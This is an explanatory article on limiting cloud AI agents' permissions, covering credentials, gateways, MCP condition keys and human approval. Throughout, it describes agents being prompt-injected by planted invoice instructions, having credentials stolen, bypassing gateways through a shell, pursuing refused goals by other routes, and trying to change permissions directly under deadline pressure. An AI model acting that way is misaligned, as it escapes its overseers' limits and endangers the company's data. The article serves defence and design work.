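Matt Garman, AWS's chief executive, wrote on 23 November that an agent working for an employee should, at most, inherit that employee's permissions, according to Observer's *Amazon Security Chief Stephen Schmidt on What Customers Really Want* (2026). This limit would restrain a marketing trainee's agent but not that of an on-duty engineer, who already has broad permissions. Garman expects many jobs to call for narrower access.

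What an agent can still do also depends on how administrators write the policy. AWS's *Strategies for using SCPs* distinguishes deny lists, which permit everything except what they name, from allow lists, which permit only what they name. Under a deny list, an agent could use a new AWS service as soon as its role allowed it, even if nobody had considered the risk, whereas an allow list would block the service until an administrator added it.

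### The cost of blocking legitimate work

Allow lists are safer, but they block more legitimate work. If an administrator removes AWS's default SCP, which allows everything, without replacing it, every action from the member accounts fails. AWS strongly recommends testing an SCP on a few accounts before applying it to the whole organisation, and checking which services people use, to avoid locking them out.

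The shop's backup program has to delete old backups, so the SCP in the worked example exempts it. If the shop replaces that program and forgets to update the SCP, the new program won't be able to delete anything. Goodman suggests tagging every role meant for agents, and the shop could write its SCP to limit only tagged roles. That would cause fewer failures, but an agent using the engineer's untagged role would escape the limit. Because backups are so valuable, the broader limit seems better despite the occasional failure.

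Some failures come from the details of AWS's policy language. For example, an administrator can use an element called NotPrincipal to write a rule on a storage bucket that denies access to everyone except certain named roles. But this rule also blocks any named role that has a permissions boundary. A company that adds boundaries to its agents' roles could therefore cut off access the agents need, even though nobody changed the bucket. AWS recommends writing the exception a different way.

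Google and Snowflake offer gentler ways to start. Google's Agent Gateway checks an agent's connections to tools and other agents. Google Cloud's *IAM policies overview* recommends running it first in "dry-run" mode, which logs what the gateway would have blocked but lets it through. Snowflake says many of its early customers began with read-only access, watched what their agents did, and then wrote a more tailored scope. Dry-run mode doesn't interrupt work, but it provides no protection, so it belongs in a test environment, as Google advises. Read-only access prevents damage to data from the first day, but it can stop an agent from finishing a repair.

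In Clubic's *Pourquoi Amazon ne veut plus d’humains pour surveiller certaines IA*, Eric Brandwine, a vice president and distinguished engineer at Amazon Security, says that an agent refused without a reason tries to reach the same goal by other means. He says it does better if the refusal explains the effect on production, and he recommends putting the constraint in the agent's original instructions. If the cloud refused to let the shop's agent change the reporter's settings, for example, the agent might rename the billing folder instead. The ceiling therefore has to cover the alternatives too, because a well-explained refusal only makes the agent less likely to try them.

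### The case for buying a ceiling

Sonrai Security's Cloud Permissions Firewall uses access records to generate a single policy that removes unused permissions and blocks risky ones. Sonrai's *AI in AWS* argues that access reviews typically overlook agents, and that anyone with enough permissions can switch off the filters AWS provides for agents on Bedrock. Sonrai supports its case for automation with examples of customers failing to maintain AWS's own permission limits, though it doesn't say outright that those limits are too hard to maintain. It also recommends service control policies (SCPs) as a ceiling, so its disagreement with AWS is mainly about whether people can keep the limits up to date by hand.

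Native gives more specific evidence of the difficulty. A company that sets up an RCP from the command line or with Terraform, a tool that creates cloud resources from written files, must separately enable that type of policy for the organisation. Otherwise, Native warns, AWS accepts the policy but doesn't apply it. AWS Control Tower, a service for managing many accounts, offers ready-made RCP controls for only the five services that RCPs covered at launch. To protect anything else, a company has to write its own policy.

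Automation is easiest to justify for a company with hundreds of roles that each need a different boundary. It matters less for a short list of actions no agent should ever take. The shop's rule on backups and access settings would rarely need changing, however many agents the shop added. A policy generated from past use can also omit permissions needed only in emergencies.

Companies that use several clouds have a harder problem, because none of these limits applies in another provider's cloud. Madelein van der Hout, a senior analyst at Forrester, told Observer that large companies will need to govern agents across clouds as a single environment, and that the industry hasn't fully solved this. Van der Hout also advises customers who get their infrastructure, agent platform and security controls from one provider to find independent ways to test those controls. The shop could start by using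 the agent's own credentials to try to delete a spare backup and remove the boundary, and checking that AWS blocks both attempts.

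## Temporary credentials and access granted per task

A ceiling limits an agent's permissions for as long as the ceiling is in place, but the agent that repairs the cost reporter needs its 4 permissions for only a few minutes. If the agent keeps them between repairs, they are standing access, meaning permissions that remain in force even when no task is under way. To reduce standing access, advisers recommend credentials that expire, permissions that end with the task, and secrets that the agent never sees. They often recommend all three together, but an agent can have any one without the others.

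### Credentials, permissions and secrets

A credential can expire while the permissions behind it stay the same. Google Cloud gives each agent a certificate that lasts 24 hours and replaces it automatically, so an agent with a broad role keeps that role each time its certificate is replaced. In its guidance on temporary access, Google Cloud notes that a user with permission to create short-lived tokens for a service account can use that account's access "at any time".

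Just-in-time access means the cloud grants permissions when a task needs them and withdraws them automatically afterwards. This limits what the agent may do between tasks, whatever credential it uses.

A credential proxy attaches a secret to the agent's requests without showing it to the agent. But the agent may still be able to use the secret at any time, and the secret may never expire.

| Arrangement | Credential expires | Permissions end with the task | Agent never holds the secret |
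|---|---|---|---|
| Daily certificate and a permanent role | Yes | No | No |
| Permanent key and a temporary role | No | Yes | No |
| Proxy with a permanent key and a permanent role | No | No | Yes |
| Proxy that obtains a short-lived credential limited to each call | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### AWS's credentials for a single task

AWS recommends that agents get all their AWS credentials from its Security Token Service (STS), which works as follows:

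1. When a task starts, the agent's program sends STS a request called AssumeRole, which names a role.
2. The program attaches a session policy that narrows the role to what the task needs, and asks for a lifetime of 15 to 60 minutes.
3. STS returns temporary credentials, which the agent uses for its calls.
4. When the time runs out, AWS stops accepting them.

AWS's *Methods to assume a role* lists 15 minutes as the shortest lifetime that AssumeRole allows. If the agent repairs the cost reporter in 3 minutes, its credentials work for another 12. Short-lived tokens expire at a set time, unless another program ends the access sooner. Okta, which sells identity products, incorrectly claims in *How to implement least privilege for AI agents* that they expire automatically when the task completes.

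AWS recommends requesting elevated permissions separately for the operations that need them, through either IAM Identity Center, its service for managing staff access, or a workflow the customer writes. The workflow should withdraw the permissions when the operation finishes or the session expires. The customer still has to decide which requests to grant.

### Microsoft's stable identity with temporary elevation

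Microsoft advises keeping one identity for the agent's lifetime and limiting how long it holds extra privileges. The agent normally has a minimal role, and when a workflow needs more, it gets a narrow temporary role that ends automatically with the workflow. The shop's agent would normally have 3 read permissions and gain the fourth permission, which lets it change the reporter, only for the repair.

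Microsoft's pages conflict on whether an agent can get a temporary Azure role this way. The training unit *Secure agent access with JIT and workload identity* uses a service called Privileged Identity Management. An administrator makes the agent "eligible" for a sensitive role, and the agent asks to activate it. If a designated approver agrees, the role lasts 1 to 4 hours.

But according to Microsoft's *Eligible and time-bound role assignments in Azure RBAC*, customers can't make applications, service principals or managed identities eligible for roles, because these identities can't perform the activation steps. Programs on Azure normally run under these identities. The reference page is probably the better guide to how the product behaves, so a team should test the training unit's method before relying on it. The page also describes roles that start and end at set times without activation.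 It doesn't exclude programs from these roles, but somebody would have to assign one for each task.

Microsoft offers agents access to Entra roles, groups and APIs through "access packages", which are bundles of permissions with an expiry date. The agent, its sponsor or an administrator can start the process, and an administrator can require up to three stages of approval. Before the access expires, the sponsor can request an extension or let it lapse. Microsoft's *Create Access Packages for Agent Resource Assignments* recommends expiry because it forces someone to justify the access again. Access packages seem better suited to an agent that needs access for months than to one making a three-minute repair.

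### Fresh proof before each privileged call

ASD's ACSC and the other Five Eyes agencies recommend just-in-time credentials for high-impact or privileged actions. They also advise that the agent prove its identity again before every privileged call and that a central service check each request against current policy.

In one example, a company's agent sorts support tickets and looks up customer accounts. The company gives an outside scheduling component broad access when the system starts, and an attacker later takes over that component. Because the agent keeps relying on the old "allow" decisions, the attacker can reach sensitive account functions that should need a new check each time.

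AWS, Azure and Google Cloud check permissions when they receive a request, so this advice matters most for a company's own tools and gateways, which may check once and store the result.

The agent can provide fresh proof with each request by signing it with a private key, so an attacker who copies a signed request can't reuse it. Google Cloud's agents do something similar when they connect through its Agent Gateway, using a standard called Demonstrating Proof of Possession. But if an agent follows an instruction in an invoice to delete a backup, it can sign that request too.

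### Google's temporary grants

Google Cloud's *Privileged Access Manager overview* recommends letting agents elevate themselves for a task instead of giving them roles permanently. The process has four steps:

1. An administrator creates an "entitlement", which lists who may ask for access, which roles they can get and for how long, and whether they need approval.
2. The agent requests a grant for a stated period.
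3. If the grant needs approval, an approver has to decide within 24 hours, or the request expires.
4. Google Cloud adds the roles, then removes them when the period ends or the agent gives them up early.

A grant can last up to 7 days, according to Google Cloud's *Create entitlements in Privileged Access Manager*. The agent can request a subset of the roles and resources in the entitlement, but Google Cloud's *Request temporary elevated access with Privileged Access Manager* lists this as a preview feature that requires a higher tier of the company's security service. Changes to access take time to spread through Google's systems, so access may start and end a little late.

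### How proxies help and what they concentrate

In his interview with Help Net Security, Thakker separates how long a credential lasts from whether the agent ever holds it. A short lifetime limits how long a leaked credential is useful, while a proxy can prevent the agent from leaking it at all. In his view, the strongest setups combine the two. The proxy checks which agent is calling, obtains a short-lived credential for that call, and attaches it to the outgoing request. When an outside service accepts only a permanent key, a proxy is the only way to keep that key out of the agent.

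Google Cloud's auth manager, by contrast, stores keys in a vault but returns them to the agent's program, which attaches them to the request. This keeps keys out of the source code, but an agent that can run commands in the same environment might still find one. When a customer adds Google's Agent Gateway and Gemini Enterprise, the gateway decrypts users' credentials and the agent never receives them.

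hoop.dev's *Least-privilege access for AI agents on AWS* promotes the company's own gateway, through which an agent asks for one connection at a time. The article argues that this leaves no standing role to audit, because the agent has neither a role nor a key. But the gateway has its own AWS role, so the standing access has moved to the gateway.

Thakker mainly warns that a proxy concentrates authority. Suppose the shop puts one proxy in front of ten agents and gives it all 36 permissions. An attacker who takes over the proxy gets all 36, however narrow each agent's own access is. The proxy therefore needs least privilege too. Thakker adds that putting a secret in a vault on the agent's own machine only moves it. Even a well-built proxy will attach a valid credential to a harmful request if the agent has permission to make it.

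### Whether short lifetimes shrink the blast radius

An agent making 20 calls a second could make 18,000 calls before a 15-minute credential expires. Deleting the shop's four databases and four backups might take 8 calls, or 0.4 seconds.

| Access lasts | Calls at 20 a second | Databases and backups at risk with the engineer's role | At risk with the repair role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 18,000 | 8 | 0 |
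| 60 minutes | 72,000 | 8 | 0 |
| 4 hours | 288,000 | 8 | 0 |
| 7 days | 12,096,000 | 8 | 0 |

Narrowing the role protects all of the databases, but shortening the access from 7 days to 15 minutes protects none of them. Slowing the agent to the limits Obsidian Security suggests doesn't make the shorter lifetime effective either, because the agent could still copy every customer record in about 13 minutes, before its access expires.

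Advocates of temporary access can fairly reply that limits on each task's permissions are supposed to prevent this damage, and AWS recommends a session policy along with the short lifetime. But a company that shortens the lifetime of its credentials and leaves its roles broad has done little about misuse during a task.

Expiry helps against theft. If a credential lasts 15 minutes, a thief who finds it in a log file the next day can't use it. This is especially important where customers can't revoke a credential early. Google Cloud's *Token types* lists service account access tokens as lasting from 5 minutes to 12 hours, with no way to revoke them.

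An attacker who is ready can still use a stolen temporary credential before it expires. Zenity's researchers stole an agent's temporary credentials with a single prompt, and an attacker who could repeat the prompt could presumably get new ones. Restricting where a credential works partly reduces this risk. AWS customers can require an agent's calls to come from an approved private network, and Google ties each of its agents' tokens to that agent's certificate.

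Expiry also removes access that people forget to revoke. ITPro's *AI agents are gaining employee-level access* describes pilot projects that go into production with their original tokens still active. In the article's survey of 800 IT leaders in the UK and US, only 21% had controls for non-human identities.

Temporary permissions also keep different tasks apart. An agent that does twenty kinds of repair in a year would need a standing role that covers all twenty, but with access granted per task, it has the permissions for only one at a time. Temporary access is less useful against prompt injection, because the agent may read a malicious invoice during a repair, when it has permission to change something. Any harmful code it added to the cost reporter would also keep running every night after the access expired.

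Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* proposes a tighter limit, which covers how many times the agent can act as well as what it can do. In its example, an employee asks an assistant for access to a dashboard and confirms the details. The assistant may then submit one request for viewing access to that dashboard, and this authority expires if unused. The shop could similarly let its agent read for 15 minutes but make only one change to the reporter's settings. Someone would have to build that control, and it would suit a known repair better than an open-ended investigation.

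### Who or what approves elevation

Google lets administrators require no approval, or one or two levels of approval with up to five approvals each. The approver can be a person, a program or another agent. Google suggests that an automated approver could check the request against a support ticket, which would speed up routine work. But if the requesting agent can open tickets, the approver may only be checking that agent's own claim. An approver that is itself an agent could also follow instructions hidden in the justification.

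Without approval, an agent that can elevate itself on request effectively has every permission in the entitlement, since a manipulated agent can request them. Requiring a request still creates a record and may prevent some accidents, but it won't necessarily stop an overeager agent. The Biometric Update article describes a test of an assistant built to file access requests. A tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and a deadline was close, and within seconds the assistant tried to change the permissions directly.

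hoop.dev suggests letting low-risk reads through automatically and requiring approval for sensitive access. At the shop, the agent could get its 3 read permissions immediately and wait for the engineer before changing the reporter.

An attacker with complete control of an agent would need human approval to reach the most critical data, as Microsoft's training unit claims, but only until someone approves a request. The attacker could wait for the agent to make a legitimate request, then use the role for up to 4 hours, or 288,000 calls at the assumed rate, without asking again.

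### When a task outlasts its credential

Suppose the shop's agent needs 3 hours to copy the customer databases to a new system. AWS administrators can allow sessions of up to 12 hours for a role, but AWS limits the session to one hour if the agent uses one role's credentials to take on another. This limit would apply to an agent that runs under a general role and takes on a narrower one for each task. A request for a longer session fails, according to a reply on AWS's question-and-answer site, re:Post. The agent would have to get new credentials at least twice during the copy.

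On Google Cloud, a requester can't hold or schedule overlapping grants with the same scope. An agent that underestimates the time it needs may therefore lose access partway through a task, then have to wait for a new grant and perhaps for an approver. The interruption could leave a database half copied. The agent could avoid the gap by requesting extra time and giving up the grant when it finishes, but if it crashed first, the access would remain until the grant expired.

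Automatic renewal also avoids the gap, but without a limit it is close to standing access. The shop could have a separate program renew the agent's credentials, but only while the engineer's task remained open and for no more than, say, 4 hours in total. The agent should not be able to extend that limit or reopen the task itself. Some long jobs don't need long access, because the agent can start them with one call and the cloud then runs them. The agent could check their progress with read-only credentials.

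## Whether limits belong on the agent's tools or on the cloud itself

Suppose the agent repairing the cost reporter opens a supplier's invoice and obeys an instruction planted in it to delete a backup. The shop could block that deletion at several points, and the advisers disagree about which one matters most.

### Four enforcement points

An enforcement point is a place where a company can stop an agent's action. The guidance discusses four:

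- **The prompt** is the text that tells the model what to do, including the developer's standing instructions, called the system prompt. The shop could write "never delete backups" there.
- **The tool list** sets which tools the agent can call. The shop could leave out every tool that deletes.
- **A gateway** is a program between the agent and its tools that checks each call, then forwards or refuses it. The shop could have it refuse any call that names a backup.
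- **The cloud's own access control** checks the request when it reaches the backup. The shop could give the agent a role without permission to delete.

Only the cloud's access control covers every route to the backup, including a command typed in a shell.

### Prompts

The advisers agree that a prompt is not a security boundary. Help Net Security quotes the SANS and AWS chapter's warning that prompts can be "bypassed, ignored, or overridden". Microsoft lists relying on prompts instead of hard limits on access as a common pitfall. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* argues that the model can't be responsible for enforcing its own limits, because a company can't trust the model's plan.

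Google Cloud also advises developers on how to write prompts. For an agent that summarises a database record, it recommends putting the record between tags, telling the model never to treat anything inside them as an instruction, and stating that summarising is the model's only task. Google also tells developers never to put untrusted data in the same context as a system prompt, although its own example puts the instructions and the record in one prompt.

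The tags take almost no effort to add and may prevent some failures. But a supplier who guessed the tag's name could write a closing tag in the invoice and follow it with new instructions, unless the shop's program removed tags from the data first. Google doesn't present the tags as sufficient, and the same guidance also recommends least privilege and deny policies.

### AWS's marks on requests from MCP servers

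AWS runs several MCP servers for its customers. The main one became generally available in May 2026 and covers all AWS APIs, according to InfoQ's *AWS MCP Server Reaches GA with Full API Coverage and IAM-Based Governance* (2026). It uses the caller's credentials, which may be an engineer's.

To let customers treat an agent's requests differently from a person's, AWS marks requests from its managed servers with condition keys, which are facts about a request that a policy can test. One key, "aws:ViaAWSMCPService", is true if the request came through any MCP server that AWS manages. The other, "aws:CalledViaAWSMCP", holds the name of the server. AWS's post on IAM for managed MCP servers describes what happens to a request:

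1. The agent calls a tool, and the MCP server authenticates the request.
2. The server adds both keys and forwards the request to the service that holds the resource, such as the storage service.
3. That service checks the caller's permissions, along with any rule that tests the keys, and accepts or refuses.

In the AWS post on MCP access, Goodman's sample policy allows reading from storage but denies deleting files and buckets if the first key is true. An engineer whose role allows deletion under another policy can still delete a file by hand, but an agent using the same role through the managed server can't. The marks also appear in AWS's logs if the customer has turned on logging of "data events", AWS's category for these requests.

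AWS adds the keys itself, so a caller can't forge them. An MCP server that a company runs itself doesn't add them, so its code has to attach session tags, which are labels on temporary credentials, when it assumes a role. Goodman's example sets the tag "AccessType" to "AI", and a policy denies deletion to any session with that tag. The company has to trust the server's code, because whoever requests the credentials writes the tag, and an altered server could leave it out. An administrator can reduce this risk by writing the role's trust policy, which controls who may assume the role, to refuse sessions without the tag.

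### Requests that bypass the marks

When an agent runs a command in a shell, the resulting request reaches AWS without the marks, so a rule that denies marked requests does not block it. Goodman calls this a "scope boundary" and says a narrow role and organisation-wide limits control this direct route.

The table shows how many of the account's 36 permissions the agent could use by each route. In the second row, the shop denies all 12 delete permissions to marked requests.

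| Role the agent uses | Through AWS's managed server | Through a shell |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer's role | 36 | 36 |
| Engineer's role, deletion denied to marked requests | 24 | 36 |
| Repair role | 4 | 4 |
| Repair role that allows only marked requests | 4 | 0 |

Even with the rule in the second row, an agent going through the managed server could still use its remaining 24 permissions to destroy the databases and backups by overwriting them, or change the access settings to remove the rule. The shop should therefore put the rule in a service control policy, which the agent can't edit from inside the account. AWS's post on managed servers includes a service control policy that denies every action taken through them.

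The last row reverses the rule by allowing only marked requests. One of Goodman's examples allows operations on EKS, AWS's service for running groups of containers (packaged programs), only if the request came through the EKS MCP server. A shell command doesn't carry that server's name, so the policy doesn't allow it, whereas a rule that denies marked requests would let it through. The stricter rule needs a role that only the agent uses, because under a shared role it would also block the engineer's own commands. It also has no effect on other credentials that the agent might find on the laptop.

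AWS published two versions of the EKS example, and a team that copied the wrong one could lock its engineers out of a production system. In the post on managed servers, the denial applies to any request whose server name is not the EKS server's. AWS counts a missing name as a mismatch, so this version also blocks engineers who type EKS commands themselves. Goodman's version adds a condition that limits the denial to marked requests.

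A newer sign-in method could close part of the gap. AWS's guide to OAuth for its MCP server explains that an engineer signs in through a browser and the agent's application then receives a token that lasts an hour and is bound to that server. The token contains AWS credentials, encrypted so that the application cannot read them. If the laptop holds no other AWS credentials, a shell command cannot sign a direct request to AWS. But many engineers keep other credentials there, and the sign-in method for unattended agents starts from ordinary AWS credentials. The token grants no permissions beyond the engineer's own, and administrators can restrict sign-in to approved applications.

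### Google's two permission checks

An agent that uses Google Cloud's MCP servers needs permission to call tools as well as permission for the resource. In Google Cloud's example, an agent that asks for information about a dataset in BigQuery, Google's data analysis service, needs "mcp.tools.call" on the project and "bigquery.datasets.get" on the data. An administrator can withhold the first permission without changing anyone's access to the data, or grant it for a single tool. One sample policy lets a user call only "list_instances", which lists servers.

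AWS also used to have separate permissions for calling its MCP server, including one for read-only tools and one for tools that write. It dropped them to simplify the system after customer feedback. According to AWS's troubleshooting page, the old permissions no longer have any effect, even in rules that deny access. A company that had used one to keep agents out could have lost that protection without changing any of its policies. To restore it, the company would have to write a new rule based on the condition keys.

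AWS's design has an advantage, though, because its marks travel with the request to the resource. A rule can therefore deny one action on one backup only when the request came through MCP. Google checks its MCP attributes only when it checks permission to call a tool, and an administrator can't combine them with any other permission in a deny policy. On Google Cloud, the shop could block a deletion tool, but it couldn't use these attributes to protect one backup while letting the same tool delete old test files.

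Google also documents that the attributes can't control its MCP server for Resource Manager, which manages projects and folders, and that only deny policies can test which application sent the call. A command typed in a shell isn't an MCP tool call, so Google's first check doesn't cover it. The agent's permission for the resource is then the remaining limit, as on AWS.

Google's guidance on AI safety recommends denying write-capable tools access to production resources. Its sample rule checks the "tool.isReadOnly" attribute and denies any tool not labeled read-only, so it treats unlabeled tools as able to write.

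### What depends on a tool's label

That rule works only if the labels are correct. MCP lets a server attach labels, called annotations, to each tool, stating whether it only reads, can destroy data, can be called repeatedly without harm, and deals with anything outside its own system. In *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary*, Hungerford, Morrow and Chang (2026) describe these labels as hints. One author maintains MCP, and the other two work at GitHub and AWS.

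Under the standard, applications should not trust the labels unless they trust the server. A malicious server could label a destructive tool as read-only, and nothing in the standard prevents it, as Vaughan (2026) points out in *MCP Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary*. Vaughan writes about OpenAI's coding agent Codex CLI, which uses the labels to decide when to ask a person for approval. He argues that the agent's actual protection comes from its sandbox.

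The danger is smaller on Google Cloud's own servers because Google runs them, so a wrong label there would more likely be a mistake than a trick. If a tool that changes settings were mislabeled as read-only, Google's rule would let the call through to the check at the resource. The call would fail there if the agent had only the 3 read permissions for diagnosis but succeed if it had the engineer's 36, so a narrower role reduces reliance on the label.

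Google Cloud's Agent Gateway can test all four labels for any MCP server in a customer's registry. If another company runs the server, a rule based on those labels could depend on that company's description of its own tools. The customer could instead check what each tool does and then base its rules on tool names.

Even a correct read-only label reveals little about a tool's risk, because it applies equally to a tool that reads the cost reporter's logs and one that reads 50,000 customers' records. Hungerford and colleagues also stress that a tool's output matters, and advise treating anything from outside as potentially untrusted. At the shop, the tool that opens suppliers' invoices is correctly labeled read-only, but the planted instruction reaches the agent through it.

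### How much a tool list restricts

Microsoft recommends giving an agent a curated set of approved tools, with an explicit allowlist for high-impact operations. Google shows how to restrict Gemini CLI, its command-line assistant, to the tools that a user names in its settings file. This also keeps out any tool that a trusted server later adds without notice. The Five Eyes guidance treats an incomplete allowlist as a risk in itself, according to Palindrome Tech's *Five Eyes aligned guidance on securing agentic AI services*.

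A tool list can also make AWS's marks more reliable. Goodman suggests removing the shell and other general-purpose tools from agents that need only MCP, which leaves MCP as their only route to AWS. That is practical for an agent that answers billing questions but much less so for a coding assistant, which uses a shell for most of its work.

The value of a list of approved tools depends on how narrow the tools are. AWS's page on its toolkit for agents says that a single tool reaches more than 15,000 API actions. A company that approves this tool approves both reading a log and deleting a database, and has to separate them some other way. AWS's documentation describes another tool on the same server that runs Python scripts the agent has written. The scripts run in an isolated sandbox, which is safer than a shell on the engineer's laptop, but the company can't tell from the tool's name what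 a script will do.

The shop could write its own much narrower tool, perhaps called "set_billing_folder", that accepts a folder name and changes that one line of the reporter's settings. The tool would have permission to change the reporter, and the agent would have permission only to call the tool. This would stop the agent from rewriting the reporter's program, which the repair role with its 4 permissions doesn't prevent. But somebody has to build and maintain the tool, and it won't help if the next fault is an expired password.

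### Engines that judge each call

A gateway can use a policy engine, a program that applies written rules to each call. The SANS and AWS guidance names two open-source options: Cedar, a policy language that AWS developed, and Open Policy Agent, an engine that many companies already use for other access decisions.

AWS's Cedar post explains that once a customer attaches a policy to the AgentCore gateway, the gateway refuses every call that no rule permits. The gateway also leaves any tool that the rules would always block off the agent's tool list, so the agent doesn't try to call it.

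Unlike a tool list, the engine can test the details of a call. In AWS's example, a shop's agent may give a bulk discount only to Platinum-tier customers who order at least 50 items, with no limited editions or seasonal specials. The customer's tier comes from a signed token that the model can't alter, but the quantity and product types come from the model's call. The rule can therefore reject a quantity of 5, but it can't check whether a quantity of 50 matches what the customer ordered, so a careful company would have the tool look up the real order.

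For the cost reporter, a rule could permit a change to the settings only if the new folder is inside the company's billing storage. A role can't enforce this, because IAM checks permission to change the settings file, not the file's new contents. Google's Agent Gateway may not be able to enforce it either, because the attributes Google lists for its rules include the tool's name, the type of operation and the four labels, but not the values in a tool call.

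Cedar has no loops and keeps no memory of earlier calls, partly so that software can analyse its rules mathematically. AWS's analysis detects rules that can never permit anything, rules that permit everything, and rules that cancel each other out. It also compares old and new sets of rules. In one of AWS's examples, an exception blocks discounts on limited editions, and a developer adds a condition so that the exception applies only to orders of more than 200 items. An order for 73 limited-edition items, which the old rules refused, now gets the discount. A reviewer could easily miss this because the extra condition looks stricter. The analysis shows what the rules permit, but the company still has to decide whether that is what it wanted.

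Because the engine doesn't remember earlier calls, it can't limit their combined effect on its own. AWS uses the example of a $500 limit on refunds. An agent could stay under that limit and still pay out twenty refunds of $400, or $8,000 in total, unless another program kept a running total and supplied it with each call. Permissions that are dangerous only in combination raise the same problem, because an engine that checks one call at a time may allow each of them.

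Microsoft warns against relying on a single check. It wants the services behind an agent to recheck the caller's identity, role and scope on every call, rather than assume the orchestrator (the program that runs the agent and passes on its calls) has done so. Otherwise, any service that relies on the earlier check becomes the system's weakest point. For example, if the shop's settings service accepted anything from the gateway, a mistake in the gateway's rules would be enough to let a bad change through.

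### Which layer should come first

The SANS and AWS authors say the most critical architectural pattern for securing agents is to deny tool calls by default. Help Net Security agrees in its article on the chapter, reasoning that the check still works when the model misbehaves or an attacker has poisoned the prompt. Goodman, who also works for AWS, puts cloud permissions first. He tells customers to start with a narrow role, then add organisation-wide limits, and only then write different rules for agents and people.

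Much of this difference comes from the kinds of agents each covers. The chapter's readers run or build agents and can often route every call through a gateway, while Goodman also writes for developers whose coding assistants could use a shell to bypass one. AWS's Cedar post describes the gateway as a checkpoint the model can't circumvent, but says the rules apply to tool traffic "routed through the Gateway". The model could still circumvent the gateway unless the company closes every other route.

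Other advisers also favour putting limits on the cloud itself. The SANS Institute's programme includes a Microsoft-sponsored text that calls identity "the foundational control plane". Sonrai Security's *Default Deny* applies the idea of refusing by default to cloud permissions, so that an agent can't create new identities or openings to the internet by any route.

Gateway vendors want a checkpoint in the data path, the connection that all of the agent's traffic has to use. hoop.dev's *AI coding agents* proposes a gateway that holds the credential for Google Cloud, sends high-risk calls for approval, removes secrets from responses and records each session. It also inspects database and cloud commands, so it could cover a shell, which a gateway for MCP calls alone would not. But it protects the cloud only if it is the agent's only path there, so the customer has to remove other credentials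 and network routes. hoop.dev also concedes that IAM still determines what the gateway can do.

PolicyLayer argues that the industry now agrees that calls should be checked at the boundary, and that the open question is whether a checkpoint covers servers outside one provider's cloud. The claim of agreement seems premature, since Goodman still relies on cloud permissions. The concern about coverage is a fair criticism of AWS's condition keys and Google's MCP attributes, which cover only the providers' own servers. It is a weaker criticism of the providers' gateways, since Google's can govern any server the customer registers.

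Each layer has information that the others lack.

| Layer | What it has that the others lack | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The task in plain words and everything the agent has read | Any text that persuades the model |
| Tool list | The agent's full set of tools, before it makes any call | Harmful use of an approved tool |
| Gateway | The details of each call, the user's claims and the response, across several services | Requests by another route |
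| Cloud access control | Every request to the resource, from any person or program and by any route | Harmful use of a permission the agent needs |

For a company that can't do everything at once, Goodman's order seems better. If the shop gives the agent the engineer's role behind a good gateway, an agent that gets around the gateway has 36 permissions. The narrow repair role limits the agent to 4 even without a gateway, and none of them covers a backup. A gateway is worth adding next for agents that need dangerous permissions, such as one that issues refunds, because a role can't distinguish proper refunds from improper ones.

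## Human approval and how much an agent may change alone

The narrow repair role lets the agent change the cost reporter, whether or not the change is correct. A gateway can check that the new folder is inside the company's billing storage, but not that it holds this month's bills. An engineer could check that, and the advisers want a person to approve at least some of an agent's actions. They disagree about which actions need approval, and some doubt that people can keep up with the requests.

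### Before each action, before the plan, or afterwards

A person can approve every action before the agent takes it. Google Cloud calls this "Human-in-the-Middle" and contrasts it with a mode in which the agent acts without waiting for approval. A person can also approve the agent's complete repair plan before it changes anything. Or the person can review the agent's report of what it has done and reverse anything that looks wrong.

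If the engineer had to approve every action in the cost reporter's repair, the agent would ask four times: to read the logs, look in the billing folder, read the settings and change one line. Only the last action could break anything. With plan approval, the agent would ask once, explaining the fault and showing the new line. With supervision after the fact, the agent would make the repair and the engineer would read about it in the morning. That would be enough here, because the engineer could put the old line back, but it wouldn't help if a customer record had leaked.

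ASD's ACSC and the other Five Eyes agencies recommend that people be able to watch and interrupt a running task, approve certain decisions beforehand, and audit and reverse the results.

Plan approval can fail if the agent shows the engineer one plan and then carries out another, by mistake or because of something it read in the meantime. The approval therefore has to apply to an exact change, and something other than the agent has to make that change.

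### Proposing a change and applying it

Software teams already have a way to do this. Suppose the shop keeps the cost reporter's program and settings in a repository, a store of files that records every change. A separate program, the deployment pipeline, copies approved changes into production. The repair then goes as follows:

1. The agent reads the logs and the billing folder and finds that the folder has moved.
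2. It corrects the settings on its own branch, a working copy that doesn't affect production.
3. It runs a plan, which compares the branch with production and lists the differences. Here the plan shows one changed line and no deletions.
4. It opens a pull request, which asks the engineer to accept the change.
5. The engineer reads the differences and accepts them, and the pipeline applies them.

In his interview with Help Net Security, Thakker says agents' infrastructure changes should go through review. He treats proposing and applying a change as separate permissions, so the agent may commit to its own branch and open a pull request but may not merge it. He wants the repository to enforce this limit, so that it holds even if the agent gets around its own command policy.

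The agent now needs only the 3 read permissions in production, because the pipeline has the fourth. This also makes it harder for a manipulated agent to add code that makes the reporter copy the customer databases. The code would appear in the pull request, where an engineer who expected one changed line would see several. This protection works only if the engineer reads the pull request and the agent cannot alter the pipeline.

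A 2026 survey of research on AI in network and IT operations argues for the same separation, which it calls a propose-commit split. According to Help Net Security's *When your AI assistant has the keys to production*, the model would reason, gather evidence and draft changes but never write to production. Every change would pass through a gate that the model can't bypass. The gate would check the change against written policies, confirm that certain conditions still hold, refer it to a person if its blast radius is high, and release it in stages that operators can reverse.

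The survey's reason is that operations agents act on tickets, logs, chat messages and runbooks (written instructions for handling faults), all of which an attacker may be able to influence. In one attack it describes, someone falsifies the measurements and logs the agent uses for diagnosis. A human reviewer is vulnerable to this too. If false logs show that the billing folder has moved, the agent's proposal will look sensible to the engineer reading the same logs. The automatic checks are more useful here because they don't depend on the diagnosis. For example, the gate could require that the new folder contain files from the past day.

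The split also doesn't protect against retrieval jamming, the survey's term for an attack that fills the agent's reference material with documents that make it refuse to work. The gate has no harmful change to stop, and the problem goes unrepaired because the agent never submits a fix.

AWS supports part of this idea. *Agents at the center* (Albertson, 2026) quotes Neha Rungta, a director of applied science at the company, as saying that an agent "should pick its plan, but definitely not its permissions". The survey's approach is stricter because the agent can pick the plan but can't carry it out.

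### Which actions need a person

The Five Eyes agencies say organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and that a person should approve any high-impact action before an agent takes it. They list system resets, data leaving the network and the deletion of critical records as examples of actions where mistakes have serious consequences.

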